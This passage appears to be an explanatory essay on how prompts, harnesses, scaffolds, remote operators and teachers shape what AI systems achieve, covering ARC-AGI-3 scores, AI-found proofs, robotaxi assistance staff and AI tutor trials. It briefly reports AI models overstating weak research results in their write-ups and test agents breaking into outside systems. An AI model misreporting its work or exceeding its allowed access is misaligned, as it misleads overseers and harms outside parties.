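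Assigning a model a role, such as "you are a physicist", does little for factual accuracy. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no general improvement over using no role. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have improved accuracy, but they found no reliable way to predict the best role in advance. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues found much the same with six later models in *Playing Pretend* (2025). Expert roles made no significant difference for five of the six, and roles such as a young child often lowered accuracy. As Germani and Spitale put it, telling a model to act as a cardiologist may change how it frames an answer, but it doesn't give the model expertise it lacks.

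So skill with phrasing probably matters less than it did, at least for questions with a known answer. But the models in these tests are all more than a year old, and everyday requests are usually vaguer than exam questions. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and is most useful to people who know how to engage with it. Users still benefit from telling even a very capable model what they know and what they want.

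### Loops, tools and compute-equivalent gain

A scaffold runs the model in a loop:

1. Plan: the model reads the goal and the record so far, and chooses the next step.
2. Act: the model writes a command, and the scaffold carries it out, for example by searching the order database.
3. Observe: the scaffold adds the result to the prompt.
4. Retry: if the result shows a mistake, the model revises its plan and goes round again.

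The last step only helps if the model can recognise a mistake. Suppose an agent completes a task in 40% of independent attempts. With a test that catches every failure, three attempts give it a 78% chance of success, by the pass@*k* formula. If it can't tell good attempts from bad ones and picks one at random, its chance is still 40%. A refund assistant that never opens the policy page could retry many times without discovering its error.

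In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold or prompt. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might score 40% alone and 55% with a scaffold. If a similar model needs 6 × 10²⁴ training operations to score 55% without a scaffold, the gain is 6.

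Davidson and colleagues surveyed prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and light additional training. They estimated that most of these improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since trained some of the methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, into the models. Compute-equivalent gain also depends on the task. In the boots example, the gain from giving the assistant access to the policy page has no finite compute equivalent, because no amount of training on old text would teach it the new return window.

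### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 people to set the baseline. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

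Researchers call the scaffold used in a test a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness worked in July 2026. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model eventually lost the record of its early moves.

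The adaptation keeps the model's earlier thoughts in the prompt (retained reasoning) and summarises old material that the standard harness would delete (compaction). OpenAI designed both features for its own products and applied them to the benchmark before ARC Prize adopted what it calls a Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize describes the harness's context-management features as "provider-designed" but does not say who wrote the code that connects them to the games.

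The table shows four models' scores under both conditions. The GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from OpenAI's test on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones it uses for official scores. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
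| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness can also change which model scores highest. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, but it trails GPT-6.2 Astra in ARC Prize's *Results*, where its best score is 97.72%.

A higher reasoning setting did not make up for the lost memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% with the adapted harness and reasoning set to "none". At the other settings, it scored between 98.0% and 99.9% with the adapted harness. ARC Prize found that, on games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one.

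### Who gets the credit for the difference

The 99.9% score needed both GPT-6 Astra and the two software features. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same features, so they aren't enough on their own, and GPT-6 Astra missed more than a third of the available score without them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model, and the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the software. Neither is quite right, because both were necessary and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the score between them.

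The adapted harness contains no strategy for any game. It returns the model's own thoughts to it, and OpenAI had trained its models to work with those thoughts available. So the model deserves the credit for working out the rules and planning the moves, and the engineers for software that lets it build on what it has learned. If capability means performance under the best conditions anyone has found, GPT-6.2 Astra's capability on these games is 100%.

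ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the lower score as well. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into a task-specific system. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built by hand for one game, and scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the game-specific knowledge must have come from the people who built the harness. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the standard harness and choose for itself what to write in its notes. This tests a real skill, though human players don't forget their reasoning after each move.

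Other software that people wrote for the games also raises scores a lot without containing solutions. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent a complete log of its game, which it can search with programs. The agent scored 18.0 percentage points higher with the log than without it, and adding tools for writing notes helped little. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 65.8% of levels with a harness and 25.8% without one. Erasing what the harness had stored from earlier games made no difference, so the benefit came from how the harness made the model play.

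### Models that write their own prompts and scaffolds

Perhaps models can learn to write useful prompts and scaffolds, as people do. Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for prompts in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). They showed a model earlier instructions with their scores on a set of maths problems and asked it for better ones. One that it wrote, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", gave Google's PaLM 2 a score of 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the human-written "Let's think step by step". In its survey of earlier research, *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) likewise concludes that automatic prompts can match human ones and sometimes beat them.

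The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, describes a coding agent that edits the code of its own scaffold, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps promising versions as starting points for more edits. Over 80 rounds, its score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%, while the weights of the underlying model stayed the same. Its edits included better tools for editing files. People wrote the first version, the procedure for choosing among versions and the tasks used to measure improvement.

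By 2026, models were building tools during tasks. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote parsers, planners and search programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. With the standard harness, it could not run code, but it still invented a compact notation for its notes. Tufa Labs' "The Duck", which won an interim prize in the 2026 contest, was a small open model that ARC Prize describes as playing by writing and running Python programs.

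Human engineering still helps, especially with weaker models. In a small pilot for *Continual-ARC*, Kimi K3.1 Pro did best when given written expert guidance to build a model of each game, check it and plan with it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The paper attributes the result to many choices about design, training and running the model efficiently, rather than to any single component.

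People often need to contribute to a scaffold only once. For example, someone has to decide that an agent should keep a log, but the log then works in every game without further human help. Models increasingly fill in the task-specific parts that people used to write by hand.

### Whether a prompt makes its writer an author

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to count as its authors under copyright law. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system determines how those ideas are expressed.

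One example in the Copyright Office's report is a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so the system filled them in. Revising a prompt many times doesn't change the Office's analysis. It compared this to rolling dice again until a good result comes up, and argued that copyright rewards authorship, not effort.

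An artist who uploads a drawing still has the copyright in whatever part of it remains recognisable in the output. People can also hold copyright in their own creative selection, arrangement or editing of AI material. This roughly follows the distinction between supplying something and asking for it, except that copyright covers expression and not facts. So an employee who tells a model about the 45-day window supplies the most important fact in its reply but doesn't become the reply's author. The Office also said its conclusion could change if future systems gave users more control.

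In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided in March 2025, a US federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture. He also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the court declined to consider this because he had raised it too late. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling excludes the machine as an author but doesn't establish how much a person must contribute.

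In 2024, Jason Allen sued in Colorado over the Copyright Office's refusal to register his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* unless he gave up any claim to the AI-generated parts. Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to create the picture, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic judgement. But in 2025 another Chinese court, in Zhangjiagang, rejected a designer's copyright claim over pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair, partly because she could not produce records showing how she had made them.

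## What AI agents achieve with little human input

A short prompt can now start days of research. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeta function, and left the mathematical choices to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and his later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (further copies of the model), which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. This produced a new lower bound related to the zeta function, but not a proof of the hypothesis.

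Sumner contributed almost no mathematics, but chose the problem and insisted on a second attempt. We can compare cases like this by asking who chose the problem, who supplied the method, who did the work, who checked it and who used it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time (a "blowup"). In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to any of four versions: A and B require a proof that blowup never happens, while C and D require an example in which it does and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found such an example, a vortex that spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner as it speeds up.

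OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes people steering the search throughout. On September 1, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They were already training a new model that did unusually well on mathematics, so they tried it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem.

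Staff also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler proof. Staff also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful insights between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

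None of the directions that OpenAI describes contained a mathematical idea from its staff. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' results, and the staff acted more like research directors, deciding which lines of work deserved more effort. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents worked out the steps of the proof themselves while the mathematicians directed how OpenAI used its computers.

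Those decisions involved a lot of money. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems, which would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, according to Willison's (2026) blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, named after OpenAI's. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

### The dispute over two mathematicians' work

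Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent most of a year collaborating privately on related problems, with a great deal of help from Claude and Codex. They built on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blowups driven by rough outside forces. Progress was slow until August 15, when Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published this and two related results on September 8, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that anyone can check the proofs in Lean.

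Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that its model had simply received the problem statement. During a call, he learned that a team had tried several problems, and eventually that the team had started only after news of his work reached the company. He had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. Willison quotes him as saying that when he asked about the drafts, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but left his question about training unanswered. Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force, an approach that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen and that he knew of almost nobody else trying. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone.

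OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, that nobody accessed specific user data, and that the proofs differ significantly. It offered to publish at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster says it also proposed that he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Live Science reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the pair's result, "We were curious if ours could do it too", and added that the approaches seemed different, which Buckmaster disputes.

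OpenAI originally said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It has since said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts.

The rumour helped OpenAI by prompting the whole effort, though it was partly false, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a problem about the Euler equations, not Navier–Stokes. Willison compares the situation to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for someone else's agents to find it. News that somebody has succeeded is a good reason to fund an attempt that costs millions of dollars.

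The use of an outside force is weak evidence that private ideas leaked. OpenAI gave some of its agents versions C and D of the problem, which mention the force. The agents could also read published papers in a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's 166-page proof discusses the research of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*. So OpenAI's agents may have owed their approach to these two researchers, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did, without seeing anybody's drafts.

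No public evidence indicates that OpenAI trained the model on the drafts. Popular AI explains that OpenAI may train on personal Codex sessions unless the user opts out, so it could in principle have done so. An outsider would need the training records to find out. Even then, tracing an idea through the model's weights would be hard, for the same reasons that tracing a method to particular web pages is hard.

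In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month. The unforced case is closer to what most people understand the Navier–Stokes problem to be.

### What "no human input" covers

3-SAT is the problem of determining whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. With *n* switches, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Anthropic and OpenAI both published refutations on October 26, 2026.

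According to a statement accompanying Anthropic's paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with "14M output tokens and no human input". At the price Willison used, those tokens would cost about $700. OpenAI's model found a similar algorithm on the same day.

The phrase "no human input" applies only to the search for the core algorithm. Impagliazzo and Paturi had posed the question 27 years earlier, and somebody at Anthropic presumably gave it to the model. The model also drew on existing mathematics, and the finished paper has 92 references. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI had more trouble with this stage. Its first version was "completely unreadable", according to a report in *Science*, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

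People also did little of the formal checking. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed paper. Lean itself, however, rejects any proof with an invalid step, whoever wrote or reviewed it.

But Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, so somebody still has to check that this theorem matches the one in the paper. For example, Lean could verify that a refund for 38-day-old boots breaks a 30-day rule, even if the shop's actual rule is 45 days. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. OpenAI recruited the complexity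 theorist Ryan Williams to study its proof, and Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi.

So far, only theorists have a use for the algorithm. The number of steps it needs grows roughly as

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *C* is a constant. The factor log log *n* / √(log *n*) eventually falls below any fixed *c*, which refutes the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. With *C* set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is 1.05 for a thousand switches, which is no better than trying every setting, and 0.97 for a million. It reaches 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow accordingly predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in practical 3-SAT software.

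The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) leaves theorists with plenty of work. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, and they can no longer rely on that assumption. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A still simpler refutation followed a month later, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

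### Research questions on which agents fell short

Agents have done much worse on some AI research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results.

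The sample is small, and authors who have spent months on one answer may judge a different one harshly. The study also predates the models behind the autumn's mathematical results. Still, in the two shadowed papers, the agents had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question and when the evidence was good enough, which most benchmarks don't test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, observes that agents had mostly shown progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

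The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

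Epoch AI's task had a numerical measure of success, so a way to check results is not enough. The checks also need to be reliable and take little time and compute. An agent working on a proof can test a step in Lean and get a definite answer, often within seconds. An agent working on a training method has to train a model to test each idea, and a small improvement may be due to chance. The agent can also describe a weak result as strong, whereas Lean would reject a similar gap in a proof.

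### Longer tasks and Anthropic's own research

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluator METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and defined a model's time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. In a November 2026 post on capabilities relevant to AI research, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

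A horizon of 27 hours means that the model fails half of the tasks that would take a person about that long, which is more than three working days. If nobody can tell which half, a person may have to inspect or redo all of them. The model is more reliable on shorter tasks. If the odds of success double each time the task length halves, it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take just under 7 hours and 95% of those that take about an hour and a half. An agent may therefore need no help with a long task if a test catches its failures, but constant supervision on a much shorter one if an undetected mistake would have serious consequences.

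Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers wrote no more by hand than in 2024, Claude's share would be almost 98%. Engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its code. They can hardly read 45 times as much code with the same care, and Import AI notes that developers increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code too.

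Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The gap between 90% for writing code and 26% for leading research fits what Kirgis and colleagues found, since their agents could do the engineering but not answer the questions. But Claude's share of research leadership grew so quickly over those six months that the results of a study from July may already be out of date.

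### Why checkable problems need fewer people

The table compares three of these projects and the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

| | Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Euler with a smooth force, Buckmaster and Alpöge | 3-SAT, Anthropic | AI research questions, Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | OpenAI staff, from Clay's list, after a rumour | The two mathematicians | Presumably Anthropic staff; Impagliazzo and Paturi had posed it | The authors of two unpublished papers |
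| Who supplied the method? | The agents, with published mathematics to draw on | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, then the pair and their models | The model, with published mathematics to draw on | The agents |
| Who did the work? | About 10,000 agents, with staff redirecting them | The pair and several models | The model; staff helped with the presentation | The agents |
| Who checked it? | Lean, with GPT-6 Astra writing the formal proof | Lean and the pair | Lean, AI reviewers and volunteers | The papers' authors |
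| Who made use of it? | OpenAI, to demonstrate its model, and mathematicians | Mathematicians | Theorists, who simplified it | The researchers, as evidence about agents |

An automatic check saves human work because most attempts at a hard problem fail. If each attempt at a proof has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof. A mathematician who needed a week to read each attempt would take 192 years to read them all. With the proof checker Lean, a computer can discard the failures, and the mathematician only has to read a proof that passes.

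In October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's solutions to 372 open problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), these were fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI had given the AI, so it must have failed on more than 3,300 others. Those failures used computing power but took hardly any of a mathematician's time. OpenAI had put only some of the proofs into Lean, and people have more work to do on the rest.

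Until recently, putting a proof into computer-checkable form took a lot of human labour. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recalls that several well-known projects to do this, including one led by Tao, needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. GPT-6 Astra did the same kind of work for Navier–Stokes in 17 hours. Training on verifiable rewards also relies on automatic checks, so models tend to be strongest on problems that need the least human checking.

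People still have to decide whether a formal statement means what they intended, and to understand the result if they are to build on it. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes most of October's papers as hard to read even for experts, and predicts that people will eventually produce readable versions. AI can help with this too. Claude produced a better-written version of one of OpenAI's proofs when Fortnow asked for one.

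In each of these cases, people also built the models, paid for the computing and set the agents' limits. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated its agents, a sensible precaution after test agents had broken into outside systems in July.

Choosing problems may be the easiest remaining human contribution to automate, at least in mathematics. A program could give a model every question on a list of open problems, and a model could write new ones. But mathematicians put Navier–Stokes on such a list because they wanted to understand fluids, and they had spent decades working out which precise question was worth a prize. A model that generated a million true theorems would still need a standard for deciding which mattered, and so far people have supplied that standard.

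## How organisations, operators and supervisors make a system work in use

OpenAI's agents could fail at thousands of mathematical problems without harming anyone, but a driverless taxi that fails can hurt people. The companies that run these taxis employ staff to help when the software can't reliably determine what to do.

### The staff behind driverless cars

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent looks at the scene on a screen and answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the latest available staffing figures. As of February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, or fewer counting only the cars on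 the road at a given moment.

Waymo has too few agents for them to be secretly driving the cars. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so even if the agents were always busy, each ride would get less than two minutes of their time. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, their four million miles a week take about 267,000 hours, more than 20 times the agents' total. But a few seconds of advice may still decide whether a car gets past a roadblock.

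Other published ratios are lower. The Chinese company Pony.ai reported 20 cars per remote operator in early 2025, according to Human Progress. Goldman Sachs estimates six cars per remote worker now and 26 by 2035, according to Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. The ratios may differ partly because some count people on duty and others count people on the payroll. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time workers, so Waymo would need about 300 employees to keep 70 agents on duty, or one employee for every ten cars.

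Companies differ in what they let the staff decide. Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its agents can't steer or brake, with one exception. To get a stopped car off a fast road, specially trained staff can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, though Waymo said nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla's operators may change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. At Pony.ai, Wong describes how an operator can approve a car's plan to pull aside for an ambulance, but the car does the manoeuvre itself. Pony.ai's cars now need less help with driving, and its operators spend more of their time on passengers, such as a rider who panicked at an ordinary U-turn and whom an operator calmed.

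The best way to measure how much a self-driving car service depends on its remote staff would be to withdraw them and count the trips that failed. The next best evidence would be how often they step in, but all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose this, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers. Several companies say a car that loses contact with its operators will stop somewhere safe. If so, withdrawing the staff would mostly leave cars stranded, and the service depends on people more to finish some trips than to avoid collisions.

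Bad advice from a human can be worse than none. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a human agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that doesn't settle the cause. The car's software could have rejected the answer but didn't, so the ability to reject advice is a weak safeguard when the software requests it because it can't resolve the question itself.

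Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or saw outdated images. A missing licence seems unlikely, because the agents without US licences work in the Philippines. Outdated images are possible, but Waymo's typical delay within the US is 150 milliseconds, which matters much less for a stationary car than for one steered remotely.

Robotaxi services need other workers besides remote staff. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research by Leah Kaplan and colleagues, who found that automation splits a driver's tasks among several jobs, including cleaning, maintenance and roadside help. An earlier model by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that robotaxis could cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76%, which would leave 24% to 43% of them.

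Some services sold as automatic have depended on people far more heavily. Presto Automation sold restaurants an AI system, Presto Voice, to take drive-through orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. The company had disclosed in late 2023 that off-site workers, some of them in the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. Customers could not have told whether a person was helping with their order, so it matters that the robotaxi companies do not say how often people help their vehicles, even though Waymo's staffing figures rule out anything on Presto's scale.

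### Three trials of AI tutors

An AI tutor needs no operator, but someone has to decide when students use it and what for. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' results vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
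|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Pupils in remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools | Students of 30 instructors |
| Tool | Google's Gemini, in a mode meant to guide and not just answer | Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor, Khanmigo | A tutor built into the course |
| How students used it | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned around it | During practice, if they chose to ask | Students in some sections had access |
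| Effect | +0.26 SD on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in maths over a school year | −0.37 SD in final grades |

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) randomly assigned half the classrooms within each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The teachers set the goals, wrote opening prompts, led a discussion afterwards and summed up. About 69% of pupils in these classrooms reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had requested. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the maths tests.

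Stronger pupils gained more. The estimated effect rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of earlier skill, so it would be about 0.45 SD for a pupil one standard deviation above average and 0.06 SD for a pupil one standard deviation below. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an average gain could also widen the gap between pupils.

In *One Click Away*, a study in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) set the AI tutor to coach pupils without giving answers. Almost all the pupils tried it, but the median pupil sent it messages on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have added little. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who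 founded the organisation, prefers a figure of 0.14 SD. That figure estimates the effect of a full year of active participation for pupils below grade level, but getting pupils to use the programme was the main difficulty in Tennessee.

The university result is the most worrying. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring…* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that access to the tutor lowered final grades. A plausible explanation is that students let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves, but the lower grades alone don't establish this.

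The three trials can't establish that AI tutors work when teachers direct them, because they also differed in the tool, the students' ages, the length of use and how researchers measured learning. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so a tutor probably had more to add there. The pupils who used Gemini also got tablets or computers, while the others had ordinary lessons. The Sierra Leone estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The true effect could be as small as the one in Tennessee, though it is very unlikely to be as bad as the one at the university.

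Experiments that hold the tool fixed and change how people organise its use are more informative. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, helped schools in India protect practice time, supervise pupils and follow their progress on Khan Academy. Weekly use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a small experiment with 95 undergraduates in which using an AI assistant raised test scores by 0.86 standard deviations when prompts followed a set structure, but had almost no effect otherwise. But the same review includes an experiment by Franco and colleagues in which neither guided nor unrestricted access made a difference.

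University teachers can get good results too. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools, such as simulated business partners for students to question, and randomly decided which classes would use them first. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 SD or 0.32 SD, depending on whether the analysis counted classes or students. They credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes. That is plausible, but no group in the trial used a standard tool with the same technical support, and instructors who agree to design a tool may put more effort into the whole course.

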